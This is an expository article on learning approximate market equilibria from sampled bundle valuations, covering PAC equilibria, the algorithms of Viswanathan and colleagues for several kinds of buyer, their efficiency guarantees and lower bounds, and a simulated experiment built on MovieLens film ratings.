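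### Bundles outside the distribution

The guarantee of a PAC equilibrium covers only bundles that the distribution produces. If a shop's records contain only pairs of goods, every buyer in a PAC equilibrium might prefer an easily affordable single good to the bundle they receive.

Balcan and colleagues defend this kind of guarantee for coalition games. They argue that the groups that formed in the past predict well which groups will form in future, so if all the observed groups had at most two members, the payments should give no pair a reason to break away. The same argument applies to a market where buyers consider only bundles like those in the samples. Customers who choose among a shop's ready-made packages may behave this way, as may spectrum bidders who settle on a few bundles before the auction.

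The PAC guarantee is less convincing for buyers who look for the best bundle they can afford. In an exact equilibrium, no buyer can afford a bundle they would prefer to their own. But with thirty goods, all bundles equally likely and ε = 0.01, an outcome can be a PAC equilibrium even if ten million bundles would each tempt some buyer. A random draw will rarely hit one of these bundles, but a buyer who searches for something better will look for exactly these.

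### Outcomes that sell the goods

Prices so high that nobody can afford anything always give a PAC equilibrium, just as they give an exact equilibrium when goods may go unsold. The learner can find this outcome without looking at the data. Viswanathan and colleagues note that it is very inefficient, since nobody gets anything. It is like overpaying everyone in a coalition game. Hedonic games have no similar solution, because every player has to be in some group and the learner has no prices or payments to adjust. A stable partition can therefore be impossible to learn, while a market always has a consistent outcome of some kind.

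Jha and Zick therefore looked for consistent outcomes that assign the goods, at least approximately. They built on a 2011 theorem by Budish, who wanted to allocate course places to students using artificial money. Such a market may have no exact equilibrium, but Budish proved that it has an approximate one if the budgets are not all equal and the organiser can change them by tiny amounts.

To apply the theorem to samples, Jha and Zick let each buyer receive only a sampled bundle or nothing, and treat all other bundles as worthless. The learner then knows the value of everything a buyer could receive, so the problem of the two rooms does not arise. For any ζ > 0, some budgets within ζ of the original ones have an outcome in which no buyer can afford a sampled bundle they prefer to their own. This holds for every class of valuations.

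The weakness is that supply and demand may not match. For each good, take the number of buyers who receive it minus one. With k goods, the squares of these numbers can add up to as much as (k/2)², which is 25 for ten goods. One good could then go to six buyers while each of the others goes to exactly one. Leaving all ten goods unsold gives a sum of only 10. Leaving everything unsold satisfies the limit whenever there are at least four goods, so the theorem as stated does not exclude the outcome with unaffordable prices. Budish's limit does not grow with the number of copies of each good, so it is much more useful for courses with many places than for a market with one copy of each good.

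The theorem also gives no practical way to compute the outcome, because its proof relies on a fixed-point theorem that shows a solution exists but not how to find it. Finding solutions in similar markets is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

Jha and Zick prove a related result for exchange economies, in which people trade divisible goods they already own. If preferences are convex, so that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and somebody wants each good, then a consistent outcome exists that assigns no more of any good than is available, though some may be left over. This proof also uses a fixed-point theorem and provides no efficient algorithm. They expected that consistent algorithms could be found for particular classes of valuations, such as gross substitutes or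 submodular valuations, but left this to later work.

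## Algorithms for four kinds of buyer, 2021

Jha and Zick had shown that a consistent outcome is good enough, but not how to compute one that sells the goods. Viswanathan and colleagues addressed this problem in budget markets with algorithms for unit-demand, single-minded, additive and submodular buyers. They presented the work in May 2021 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and revised the paper that September.

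The buyers' budgets are all different, and the learner knows them. Most of the algorithms rely on pricing a bundle at the whole budget of the buyer who gets it, so that no poorer buyer can afford that bundle or any larger one containing it. The learner can therefore serve the buyers from richest to poorest without checking whether later buyers would prefer the bundles already assigned.

### Estimating valuations or going straight to an outcome

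Indirect learning gives a PAC equilibrium if the estimates meet the two conditions in the previous section: they never exceed the true values, and each buyer's estimates are wrong on at most a share ε/n of the distribution. The proof is the same as for hedonic games. At an equilibrium for the estimates, a buyer would switch to another bundle only if the estimate for that bundle is wrong, and such bundles make up at most a share ε of the distribution across all n buyers.

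Neither condition is enough alone. If every bundle is estimated to be worth zero, no estimate is too high and any affordable assignment is an equilibrium under those estimates, but almost all the estimates are wrong. The unit-demand rule has the opposite problem. It predicts the values of sampled bundles well but overestimates the values of single goods.

Indirect learning also requires a way to compute an exact equilibrium for the estimates. The four classes differ on both points.

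| Buyers | Estimates that fit the samples and are never too high | Fast way to compute an equilibrium for known valuations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand | Not in general | Yes | Direct |
| Single-minded | Yes | Yes | Indirect |
| Additive | Not in general | None known in 2021 | Direct |
| Submodular | Not in general | None known in 2021 | Direct |

Where indirect learning fails, the learner looks for a consistent outcome and relies on the sample bounds for consistent outcomes.

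### Unit-demand buyers

When unit-demand valuations are known, an equilibrium is easy to find. The richest buyer takes their favourite good at a price equal to their budget, the next richest takes their favourite among the rest, and so on. Goods that nobody takes go to the poorest buyer for free. This is an equilibrium because each buyer gets the best good left at their turn and cannot afford any good taken earlier. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which all goods are sold gives the buyers these same favourites.

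The indirect algorithm runs this procedure on the estimates from the unit-demand rule. In the earlier example with three rooms, it can give Ann the wrong one of the two rooms that always appear together. The outcome's loss is then 1/2, no matter how many samples the learner has seen.

The direct algorithm never guesses which good is responsible for a value. It also serves buyers in order of budget, but gives each one a small bundle that is certain to contain the good they want:

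1. Take the buyer's highest-valued samples and keep only the goods that appear in all of them.
2. Remove any good that also appears in a sample the buyer values less.
3. If none of the remaining goods has been sold, sell them all to the buyer, splitting the buyer's budget equally among their prices.
4. If any of them has been sold, set the highest-valued samples aside and repeat from the first step with the next-highest value.

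In the three-room example, these steps lead to the outcome that worked in the previous section, with a loss of 0. No sample containing room 1 or room 2 is worth less to Ann than the pair, so she gets both rooms for her whole budget of 2. Ben also values the pair most, but it is already sold, so the learner sets it aside and sells him room 3 for 1.

More varied samples let the learner narrow the bundles down. Suppose there are five rooms and three buyers, Ann, Ben and Cara, with budgets of 3, 2 and 1. They report these values for three sampled bundles:

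| Rooms in the sample | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 3, 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Ann's two best samples share rooms 2 and 3. Room 3 also appears in a bundle worth only 6 to her, so it cannot be the room worth 9, and the learner sells her room 2 for 3. Ben's best sample is the first one. Rooms 2 and 3 both appear in bundles he values less, which leaves room 1, and he gets it for 2. Cara's best samples point to room 2, which is already sold. Her next best sample is rooms 3 and 5, and she gets both for 0.5 each. She also gets the leftover room 4 for free. She would still rather have rooms 2, 3 and 4, but they cost 3.5.

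The method assumes that no buyer values two goods equally, so each value Ann reports comes from one particular room. That room is in every sample for which she reports that value and in no sample for which she reports a lower one, so it survives the first two steps. If she valued two rooms equally and they appeared in separate samples, the samples would have no room in common and the algorithm would give her nothing.

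The outcome is always consistent because every sample that contains a sold good contains some buyer's entire bundle. If a sample contains a good sold to Ben, he cannot value the sample less than his bundle, because the learner removed all goods that appear in such samples. If he values it the same, it contains his entire bundle, since the bundle consists of goods that all samples of that value share. If he values it more, the learner considered it earlier and set it aside because it contained a good that a richer buyer had already bought. The same reasoning then applies to the richer buyer, and it must stop at the latest with the richest, for whom the learner never sets anything aside.

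Suppose Cara prefers a sampled bundle to her own. If it contains a good sold before her turn, it contains a richer buyer's whole bundle, so it costs more than her budget. If it contains no such good, the learner would not have set it aside, so her own bundle is worth at least as much to her, which contradicts the assumption.

Goods that never appear in the samples go to the richest buyer for free. They cannot cause an objection based on a sampled bundle, because no sampled bundle contains them.

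### Single-minded buyers

Indirect learning works for single-minded buyers because the intersection rule never overestimates a bundle's value. With five buyers, 30 goods, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound gives 1,070 samples for all five estimates to be right about a new bundle with probability 0.9. The estimates are also right about every sample, so an equilibrium for them is consistent with the samples, and the bound for consistent outcomes applies too. That bound is much larger here, at about 9,500 samples, but it grows more slowly with the number of buyers. With 100 buyers it is about 14,900, compared with about 20,800 for the finite-class bound.

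The last step is to compute an equilibrium for the estimated sets. *To Give or Not to Give* (Brânzei, Lv and Mehta, 2016) had provided an algorithm for this when buyers have equal budgets and an equilibrium exists. When several buyers want a good, the algorithm gives it to the one who wants the smallest set, at a price equal to that buyer's budget.

Viswanathan and colleagues adapt the method to unequal budgets. The learner goes through the goods one by one, tracking how much money each buyer has left. If only one remaining buyer wants a good, that buyer gets it for free. If several do, the one with the most money left gets it, at a price equal to what the next richest of them has left plus 1/n² of the difference between the two amounts. The learner raises the price slightly further if the winner would otherwise end up with exactly as much money as another buyer. All the other buyers who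 wanted the good then drop out, because they can no longer afford their sets.

At the end, each buyer either has their whole set or cannot afford it. Suppose Ben drops out because a hotel room costs more than he has left after spending the rest of his budget on other goods in his set. The whole set then costs more than his budget, and this remains true because no price falls later. The outcome is therefore an exact equilibrium for the estimates.

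The order of the goods can change who gets what. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have budgets of 3, 2 and 1. Ann wants a flight and a hotel room, Ben wants the room and a tour, and Cara wants only the tour.

- If the learner starts with the flight, Ann gets it for free. She then gets the room for 2.11, a little more than Ben has. Ben drops out, so only Cara still wants the tour, and she gets it for free. Ann and Cara are both satisfied.
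- If the learner starts with the tour, Ben outbids Cara and pays 1.11, which leaves him with 0.89. Ann then gets the room for 1.12, and Ben drops out with a tour that is useless to him. Only Ann is satisfied.

Both outcomes are equilibria, and the algorithm does not search for the better one. Doing so quickly is probably impossible in general, because Viswanathan and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some equilibrium satisfies at least a given number of buyers.

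### Envy among single-minded buyers

A PAC equilibrium does not rule out a buyer preferring another buyer's bundle that they could afford, since that bundle may be unlike anything in the samples. Yet other buyers' bundles are the alternatives a buyer is most likely to notice. Viswanathan and colleagues call an outcome envy-free if no buyer prefers another buyer's bundle that they could afford. Every exact equilibrium is envy-free. When budgets are equal, this follows immediately, as Brânzei and colleagues note, because anyone who envied a bundle could buy it.

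For learned single-minded valuations, the estimated sets may be too large, so the outcome may not be an exact equilibrium for the real buyers. It can still be free of envy, whatever the samples were. Suppose Ben goes without the goods he really wants, Ann's bundle contains all of them, and Ann holds only goods from her estimated set. Every sample that had value to Ann contains her estimated set, and therefore the goods Ben wants, so it had value to him too. Ben's estimated set is the intersection of all the samples that had value to him, including these, so it is contained in Ann's.

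Ann therefore competed with Ben for every good in his estimated set. When the learner priced the first of these goods, Ben had not yet spent anything, and one of the two had to drop out. Ann later received goods that Ben wanted, so Ben was the one who dropped out, and she must have won that first good at a price above his whole budget. He cannot afford her bundle, so he does not envy her in the sense of the definition.

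The argument leaves out goods that no remaining buyer wants, and for these goods the paper's proof does not match its algorithm. The algorithm gives them to the poorest buyer for free, while the proof assumes that they go to the richest buyer as part of a bundle that costs that buyer's whole budget. To see how this can matter, suppose Ann wants a flight, Ben a hotel room and Cara a tour, with budgets of 3, 2 and 1, and the samples are the flight with the room and the flight with the tour. The estimated sets are the flight for Ann, the flight and the room for Ben, and the flight and the tour for Cara. If the learner prices the flight first, Ann gets it for 2.11 and the other two drop out. Cara then gets the leftover room and tour for free, so the room Ben wants is in a bundle that costs nothing.

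The algorithm matches the proof if the learner gives all leftover goods to Ann and prices them to use up the rest of her money. Nobody else can then afford her bundle. The outcome is still an equilibrium for the estimates, because only buyers who had already dropped out wanted those goods, and higher prices do not bring them back. In this example, however, the change removes Ben's envy by taking away Cara's tour, which leaves one buyer satisfied instead of two.

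### Additive buyers

The learner can often predict an additive buyer's value for new bundles, but cannot in general find estimates that are never too high. For example, if a sample shows that two goods are worth 5 together, estimates for the single goods that fit it must add up to 5, so one is too high unless both are exactly right. Even with the true values, the learner may have no practical way to compute an equilibrium. Viswanathan describes this as an open problem, and the paper cites a proof that with equal budgets it is computationally intractable even to decide whether an equilibrium exists.

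The direct algorithm therefore gives up on selling every good. It has three stages, and a small example shows what they do. Ann has a budget of 3 and Ben has a budget of 2. The goods are an atlas, a novel, a cookbook and a dictionary, and the samples are as follows:

| Sampled bundle | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, novel | 6 | 5 |
| Atlas, novel, cookbook | 7 | 7 |
| Novel, dictionary | 5 | 4 |

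In the first stage, the learner looks for a sampled bundle contained in another and subtracts the smaller from the larger, repeating this until no bundle on the list contains another. The second bundle includes the atlas and novel, so subtracting them leaves the cookbook, worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben. For additive buyers, this subtraction gives the exact value of the remaining items.

In the second stage, buyers choose from the reduced list in order of budget. Each gets their favourite bundle among those with no sold goods, and the learner prices the goods in it by splitting the buyer's budget equally among them. Ann takes the atlas and the novel for 1.5 each. Ben can't get the bundle of the novel and dictionary because the novel is sold, so he takes the cookbook for 2.

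In the third stage, the learner checks the original samples. The novel and the dictionary cost 1.5 together, because the dictionary is unsold and still priced at zero. Ben can afford them and values them at 4, twice his value for the cookbook. The learner therefore sets the price of the dictionary to infinity, which Viswanathan and colleagues call burning the good, and Ben can no longer afford the pair. The other two samples cost 3 and 5, so he can't afford them either. Ann already has the sample she values most among those she can afford, and the outcome is now consistent.

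Subtracting the nested samples protects the richest buyer from having goods burned. Without the first stage, Ann would have chosen the atlas, the novel and the cookbook, together worth 7 to her, at a price of 1 each. Ben could then have afforded the atlas and novel for 2. To stop him, the learner would have had to burn one of Ann's goods.

When a tempting sample contains several goods, the learner burns an unsold one if there is one. Otherwise, it takes one of them from the poorest buyer who owns any and burns it. No buyer can afford a sample that contains a burned good, so each round burns a new good and the process ends after at most k rounds. The richest buyer never loses a good, because every tempting sample contains a good outside that buyer's bundle, and the learner chooses such a good to burn.

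This is a crude way to deal with an objection. In the example, the learner could have priced the dictionary at 0.6 and lowered the cookbook's price to 1.4. Ben could then have bought both for exactly 2, while the novel and the dictionary together would have cost 2.1, more than he has. That outcome is also consistent and sells every good, but the algorithm does not search for such prices.

Because goods can be burned, the outcome need not clear the market. Brânzei and colleagues' definition of equilibrium with indivisible goods requires every good to go to some buyer, so an outcome with burned goods does not qualify even if no bundle gives any buyer reason to object. The algorithms for unit-demand and single-minded buyers allocate all the goods.

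### The value of a broken bundle

After taking a good from a buyer, the learner usually no longer knows what the rest of that buyer's bundle is worth. In the paper's conference version, the learner counts the rest as worth 0. In the revised version, the learner leaves the recorded value unchanged but adjusts the prices of the remaining goods so that they again add up to the buyer's budget.

The second rule can produce an inconsistent outcome. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have budgets of 3, 2 and 1, and each good has a price of 1. Ann holds goods 1, 2 and 3, Ben holds goods 4 and 5, and Cara holds good 6. All three bundles are samples, and so is the pair of goods 1 and 4. Ben values his own pair at 5, goods 1 and 4 at 6, and good 6 at 3.

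Ben can afford goods 1 and 4, which together cost 2, and prefers them to his pair. The learner therefore takes good 4 from him, because he is the poorer of its two owners, and burns it. That leaves him with good 5, which may be worth anything from 0 to 5 to him. If the learner still records its value as 5, Ben does not appear to prefer good 6, and the algorithm stops. But if good 5 is worth nothing to him, he would rather have good 6, which he can afford and which is one of the samples.

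Under the conference version's rule, the learner records 0 and sees that good 6 may tempt Ben, so it takes the good from Cara and burns it too. The outcome is consistent, but the learner has burned two of the six goods over a single objection and left Cara with nothing. The learner could often burn less by computing the lowest value that the rest of the bundle could have given all the samples, which is a linear program for additive buyers. That would not help in this example, because the lowest value is 0.

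Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the same procedure gives a consistent outcome for any class of valuations, as long as the recorded values are never overestimates. The learner can always skip the subtraction and hand out whole samples, whose values the buyers have reported. The difficulty in richer classes is therefore how many goods the learner has to burn to achieve consistency.

### Submodular buyers

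No polynomial number of samples is enough to learn every submodular valuation, even approximately. The algorithm for submodular buyers does not need to learn their valuations, because it never predicts the value of a new bundle. It follows the same three stages as the additive algorithm, but uses underestimates instead of exact values.

Subtracting one sample from another tells the learner less about a submodular buyer than about an additive one. If bundle A is part of bundle B, the goods in B but not in A are worth exactly v(B) − v(A) to an additive buyer and at least that much to a submodular buyer. For instance, if Ann is submodular and values three tickets at 6 and one of them alone at 2, the other two together are worth at least 4 to her, and as much as 6 if the single ticket adds nothing to them. The learner records 4. Such an underestimate can make a buyer seem to prefer another bundle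 when she doesn't, which can lead the learner to burn goods unnecessarily. It never makes the learner miss a buyer who really does prefer another bundle.

Repeated subtraction can push the recorded values far below the true ones, so even the richest buyer may choose badly. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore let the learner use a lower bound, c, on the value to each buyer of that buyer's favourite single good. If nothing is known, c is 0.

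The learner uses c to construct a fallback bundle, which contains every good that appears in no sample worth less than c, including goods that appear in no sample at all. Any sample that contains a favourite good is worth at least c, so every favourite good must be in the bundle. The bundle is therefore worth at least c too.

Suppose Ann's favourite ticket is worth at least 5 to her, tickets 1, 2 and 3 together are worth 6, and ticket 2 alone is worth 2. A fourth ticket is not in any sample. After subtracting ticket 2's value, the learner can guarantee Ann a value of only 4 for tickets 1 and 3. The fallback bundle is tickets 1, 3 and 4. It must contain her favourite, because ticket 2 is worth only 2, so the bundle is worth at least 5 to her. A buyer gets the fallback bundle if no sample left on the reduced list guarantees a value of c and no richer buyer has taken any of its goods.

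The final stage burns goods as before. If a buyer loses a good, the algorithm records the rest of their bundle as worth 0. The outcome is consistent because every recorded value is at most the true value. As with additive buyers, some goods may remain unsold.

### Gross substitutes and XOS

Viswanathan and colleagues name gross substitutes and XOS as classes still to be studied, and no paper up to December 2026 appears to have studied either in this model. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* applies learning theory to a class of valuations conjectured to equal gross substitutes, but it studies how much demand exceeds supply at given prices, not how to find an outcome from sampled bundles.

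Part of the question has a short answer that the paper does not give. Every gross substitutes valuation is submodular, so the submodular algorithm already covers that class. XOS valuations need not be submodular, but the algorithm uses submodularity only for the inequality

v(B without A) ≥ v(B) − v(A).

Moving v(A) to the other side gives the rule for subadditive valuations. The fallback bundle requires only that an extra good never lowers a bundle's value, and the burning stage requires only that recorded values are never too high. The algorithm therefore returns a consistent outcome for all subadditive buyers, which include all XOS buyers. The paper's worst-case guarantee on the outcome's value also holds for all these buyers, because its proof assumes nothing stronger than subadditivity.

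The subtraction fails when goods are complements. If a flight and a hotel room are worth 1 together and the flight alone is worth 0, subtracting gives the room a value of 1, although it is worthless without the flight. For such buyers, the learner has to hand out whole samples or use a method designed for them, such as the one for single-minded buyers.

It remains open whether an algorithm can use the structure of gross substitutes and XOS valuations to burn fewer goods, or none. This is also open for additive buyers, whose valuations belong to both classes.

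### What the algorithms assume about the data

Every buyer must report an exact value for every sampled bundle. With five buyers, 30 goods and the 9,500 samples from the earlier bound, that is 47,500 reports. The bundles must also be drawn independently from one distribution shared by all buyers. A shop's purchase records do not meet these requirements, because each customer reveals something only about the bundles they considered.

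The unit-demand algorithm is especially sensitive to errors because it relies on samples having exactly equal values. In the example with five rooms, Ann valued rooms 1, 2 and 3 at 9 and rooms 2, 3 and 4 at 9, so the learner inferred that she wanted room 2. If she reports 9.01 for the second bundle, that error of a penny is enough to lose the guarantee, because the learner treats the bundle as her only highest-valued sample. Rooms 2 and 3 also appear in the first bundle, which she now seems to value less, so the learner removes them and sells her room 4, which may be worthless to her. The single-minded algorithm has a similar weakness, since its estimated set can lose a good that the buyer needs if a single worthless bundle is recorded as valuable.

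The budgets must be known and different, although the unit-demand algorithm needs only their order and one number between each neighbouring pair. That is enough because each buyer's bundle can cost any amount between their own budget and the next poorer buyer's. If two budgets are almost equal, though, a small error in them can make a bundle too expensive for its owner or affordable to another buyer who prefers it.

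Buyers must also report honestly, and the algorithms give them no reason to. Consider three rooms and four unit-demand buyers, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, in decreasing order of budget. The samples are rooms 1 and 2, and rooms 2 and 3:

| Rooms in the sample | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Room 2 appears in both samples, so the learner rules it out as the source of any buyer's higher value. Ann gets room 1 and Ben gets room 3. Cara's first choice, room 1, is taken. Her other sample is worth 5 to her, but the samples do not show whether that value comes from room 2 or room 3. Because room 3 is also taken, the learner sets that sample aside and Cara gets nothing. Dan gets nothing from the samples either, but he receives the leftover room 2 for free because he is the poorest buyer.

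The outcome is consistent because each sample contains a room that Cara cannot afford. But if her value of 5 comes from room 2, she envies Dan, who has it for free. She could have had it by claiming to value both samples equally. The learner would then have kept the one room in both samples, found it unsold, and given it to her at a price equal to her budget.

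## How much value the learned outcomes deliver

A consistent outcome may be worth almost nothing to the buyers, since prices that nobody can afford are consistent with any samples. To measure what an outcome delivers, Viswanathan and colleagues use the efficiency ratio. This is the total value that buyers get from the outcome, divided by the total value they get in the best exact equilibrium:

(v₁(A₁) + … + vₙ(Aₙ)) / (v₁(A₁*) + … + vₙ(Aₙ*)).

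Here Aᵢ is buyer i's bundle in the outcome, and Aᵢ* is their bundle in whichever equilibrium has the highest total.

The ratio can be greater than 1 because an equilibrium of a budget market need not maximise total value. In the earlier example of two rooms, Ann gets the large room in equilibrium and the total value is 7, while the reverse assignment is worth 9. If every sample contains both rooms, the reverse assignment is a PAC equilibrium when Ann pays 3 for the small room and Ben pays 2 for the large one, because neither can afford both rooms. Its efficiency ratio is 9/7, or about 1.29, even though Ann would prefer Ben's room and could afford it.

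Adding up values makes sense only if they are on a common scale. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that each buyer's favourite single good is worth that buyer's budget, except when buyers are single-minded. Ann has a budget of 3, so her values for the rooms become 3 and 2 instead of 6 and 4. Ben has a budget of 2, so his become 2 and 0.4 instead of 5 and 1. The equilibrium total is now 3.4 and the reverse assignment is worth 4, so the ratio falls to about 1.18. This budget normalisation does not change what any buyer would choose, but it gives richer buyers more weight in the total. A single-minded buyer's wanted set is worth 1 whatever the budget, so the total for these buyers is the number who get the set they want.

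### What the algorithms guarantee

The direct algorithms, and the indirect one for single-minded buyers, have the following guarantees for any distribution and any number of samples.

| Buyers | Guaranteed ratio | 50 buyers, 30 goods | 30 buyers, 50 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand | 1/min(n, k) | 1/30 | 1/30 |
| Single-minded | 1/min(n, k) | 1/30 | 1/30 |
| Additive | 1/k | 1/30 | 1/50 |
| Submodular | 1/k | 1/30 | 1/50 |

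The guarantees are low because, outside the single-minded case, only the richest buyer is certain to get a valuable bundle. That buyer chooses first and never loses a good, so their bundle is worth at least their budget b₁. No single good is worth more than b₁ to anyone. If buyers are unit-demand, at most min(n, k) of them can get a good, so no outcome is worth more than min(n, k) · b₁. An additive or submodular buyer may benefit from every good, so the total can approach k · b₁ even when there are few buyers. The proof for submodular buyers also needs the normalisation because it gives the learner the value of each buyer's favourite good, which the algorithm uses to build its fallback bundles.

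With single-minded buyers, at least one gets the whole set they want, but that buyer may not be the richest. Suppose Ann has a budget of 3 and wants a flight and a hotel room, Ben has 2 and wants only the flight, and Cara has 1 and wants only the room. Ann pays 2.11 to outbid Ben for the flight, which leaves her with 0.89. Cara, the poorest, then outbids her for the room and is the only one who gets everything she wants.

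Viswanathan and colleagues call the unit-demand bound weak and point out that giving every good to the richest buyer would achieve the same ratio. That assignment might not be consistent, but the learner can make it so by giving the richest buyer the same bundle as before and pricing all other sampled goods out of reach. This outcome has the same guarantee, although it leaves everyone else with nothing. The guarantee therefore does not measure how well the algorithm serves the other buyers.

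The guarantee can be better if values do not vary too much. If no unit-demand buyer values their favourite good at more than σ times their least favourite, indirect learning has an efficiency ratio of at least 1/σ. This is because it gives one good to each buyer who would get one in equilibrium, and any good is worth at least 1/σ as much to them as their favourite. For film ratings between half a star and five stars, σ is at most 10, so the ratio is at least 1/10 even with thousands of films. However, the outcome may not be a PAC equilibrium.

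For additive buyers, it helps if no good appears in two different sampled bundles, as when a shop sells only fixed, non-overlapping packs. The algorithm then does not need to burn any goods. If it is also true that no buyer values any good at more than ρ times what another buyer does, each good is worth at least 1/ρ as much to its owner as to anyone else, so the efficiency ratio is at least 1/ρ.

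### Why no algorithm can guarantee more

Suppose two rooms always appear together in the samples. Ann and Ben have budgets of 3 and 2.9, and each reports that the pair is worth their whole budget. Each wants only one of the rooms, but the learner cannot tell which from the samples. If the learner gives Ann one room and Ben the other, both may get the wrong room, for a total value of 0. Giving both rooms to Ann guarantees a total value of 3. If they want different rooms, an equilibrium is worth 5.9, so the learner can guarantee only about 0.51 of the equilibrium value.

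The general proof uses the same idea with n buyers and k goods. The only sample is the set of all goods, which each buyer values at their budget. Budgets are almost equal, each buyer wants a single good, and the min(n, k) richest buyers all want different ones. If the learner divides the goods among several buyers, each may want a good that went to the next buyer, and the last may want one that went to the first, so nobody gets anything they want. If the learner gives all the goods to one buyer, the total value is at most b₁, while the best equilibrium is worth almost min(n, k) · b₁. More samples do not help if the distribution always produces the same bundle.

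Dividing the goods at random does not help either, though the paper's proof does not consider this. If all ways of assigning different favourites to the richest buyers are equally likely, a buyer who receives a of the k goods gets their favourite with probability a/k. These probabilities add up to at most 1 across all buyers, so the expected total is at most b₁ however the learner divides the goods.

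The construction works for unit-demand and additive buyers, and a version in which every favourite is worth 1 works for single-minded buyers. When there are fewer additive buyers than goods, the proof also uses goods that appear in no sample. Each of these goods is worth a full budget to one unknown buyer, so the best equilibrium is worth almost k · b₁. The learner, however, cannot rely on getting any value from them.

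Milder versions of the problem arise whenever goods come in fixed groups. Suppose a shop sells 30 films in 10 packs of three, and 30 customers with nearly equal budgets each want a different film. From the samples, the learner can tell which pack contains each customer's film, but not which film it is. The learner can satisfy 10 customers by selling whole packs, or break up the packs and risk satisfying nobody. The guaranteed ratio is therefore about 1/3.

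Similar limits apply to simpler problems. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) considers a learner who wants the most valuable bundle of a given size under a coverage valuation. Polynomially many samples are enough to predict such valuations well. But whatever distribution the samples come from, for some coverage valuations they are not enough to find a bundle within a constant factor of the best. In the hard cases, the goods fall into groups, and the learner cannot tell from the samples which groups are good. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) avoids this result by having each sample also include information about the valuation's structure, although some distributions remain hard.

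*Learning Anonymous Pricing for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) gives a much stronger guarantee under different assumptions. The learner can sample from the distributions of the buyers' values, and there are many copies of each good. Fixed prices learned from polynomially many of these samples achieve a 1 − ε fraction of the best possible total value.

### When goods enter bundles independently

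The worst case depends on goods that always appear together. Under a product distribution, where goods enter bundles independently, this rarely happens for long. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the direct algorithm for unit-demand buyers then finds the best equilibrium with high probability, under four conditions:

- There are more than three goods.
- Each good's chance of being in a bundle is at least 1 − r and at most β, where r = √(2e^(−1/k) − 1) and β is at most (1 + r)/2.
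- There are at least max(n²k², k⁴) samples.
- Each buyer prefers fewer than M goods to the one they get in equilibrium, where M = max(ln n, ln k)/ln(1/(1 − β)).

The probability that the efficiency ratio is exactly 1 is then at least

1 − 2nM · e^(−k/4).

With 40 buyers, 40 goods and each good in half the bundles, the theorem requires 40² × 40² = 2.56 million samples. M is 5.32, so each buyer must get one of their six favourite goods. The probability of reaching the best equilibrium is then at least 0.98. With 5 buyers and 10 goods, the theorem requires 10,000 samples, about ten times the number of bundles, and its lower bound on the probability is −1.7, which gives no guarantee. The conference version has max(n, k) instead of k in the exponent, which makes no difference in either example.

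A more direct count, which is not in the paper, shows that far fewer samples are enough. Suppose each good is in half the bundles, and Ann gets her t-th favourite good in equilibrium because richer buyers take the t − 1 goods she likes more. The learner ignores samples that contain any of those t − 1 goods. One remaining sample that contains either her good or a given less-preferred good, but not both, is enough to tell the two apart. A random bundle lacks all the goods she likes more with probability 2^(−(t − 1)) and contains exactly one of the other two with probability ½, so it is useful for this comparison with probability 2^(−t).

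All m samples therefore fail to separate her good from a particular other good with probability (1 − 2^(−t))^m. The chance that her good never appears in the remaining samples is the same. Adding up these risks over all goods and buyers gives a total chance of failure of at most

nk · (1 − 2^(−t))^m.

With 40 buyers, 40 goods and t = 6, this falls below 0.02 after 717 samples, compared with the theorem's 2.56 million. With 5 buyers, 10 goods and t = 4, it falls below 0.05 after 108 samples.

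The condition on preferences is a much bigger obstacle than the number of samples. If 40 buyers rank 40 goods independently and at random, the poorest buyer gets the last good left, which has only a 15% chance of being one of their six favourites. The chance that all 40 buyers get one of their six favourites is less than one in a thousand. The problem is worse when preferences agree, because if everyone has the same ranking, the seventh-richest buyer gets their seventh choice. The number of samples needed roughly doubles with each step down a buyer's ranking, so learning an outcome where a buyer gets their twentieth choice would take millions.

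Smaller bundles make the condition easier to meet. If each good is in only a tenth of the bundles, the condition can hold even when a buyer prefers up to 35 of the 40 goods to their own, because many samples contain none of the 35. The theorem's bound on the probability is then 0.87.

For buyers with arbitrary preferences, Viswanathan and colleagues prove a weaker result. The fifth-richest buyer can lose at most four preferred goods to others, so the algorithm still gives the first few buyers what they would have in equilibrium. Later buyers' equilibrium goods are worth at most ρ times what the algorithm gives them, since otherwise a richer buyer would prefer those goods and could afford them. The efficiency ratio is therefore at least ln n/(ρn · ln(1/(1 − β))) with high probability. With 40 buyers and each good in half the bundles, this is 0.13/ρ, which improves on the worst-case guarantee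 of 0.025 only if ρ is below about 5.

### An experiment with film ratings

Viswanathan and colleagues wanted to test the algorithms on real values for bundles, but knew of no public dataset that had them. They simulated one from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings by users of a recommendation website, treating users as buyers and films as goods. Each market assigns film screenings to a group of people, and the timetable determines the type of valuation:

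- If all the films show at the same time, nobody can see more than one, so buyers are unit-demand.
- If every film shows at a different time, buyers can see them all and are additive.
- If the films share ten time slots, a buyer can see one film per slot. Buyers also gain nothing after seeing 3, 5 or 10 films, depending on the version. These valuations are submodular.

The third type also has the gross substitutes property, because it is a weighted version of the matroid rank functions described earlier. The experiment therefore did not test submodular buyers without this property.

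The markets had 50 buyers and 30 films, 30 buyers and 50 films, or 40 of each. Budgets were random numbers between 5 and 6. A buyer's value for a film was their rating of it plus a random amount of up to 0.1 to break ties, scaled so that their favourite film was worth their budget. Bundles either included each film with probability one half or had a fixed size of 1, 3, 5 or 10 films. The algorithms received between 5 and 5,120 samples. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated each run 100 times and estimated each outcome's loss on 1,000 new bundles.

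The loss approached 0 after about 100 samples for unit-demand buyers and about 200 for the others. By comparison, the counting bound derived earlier requires about 13,700 samples for 50 buyers and 30 goods at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

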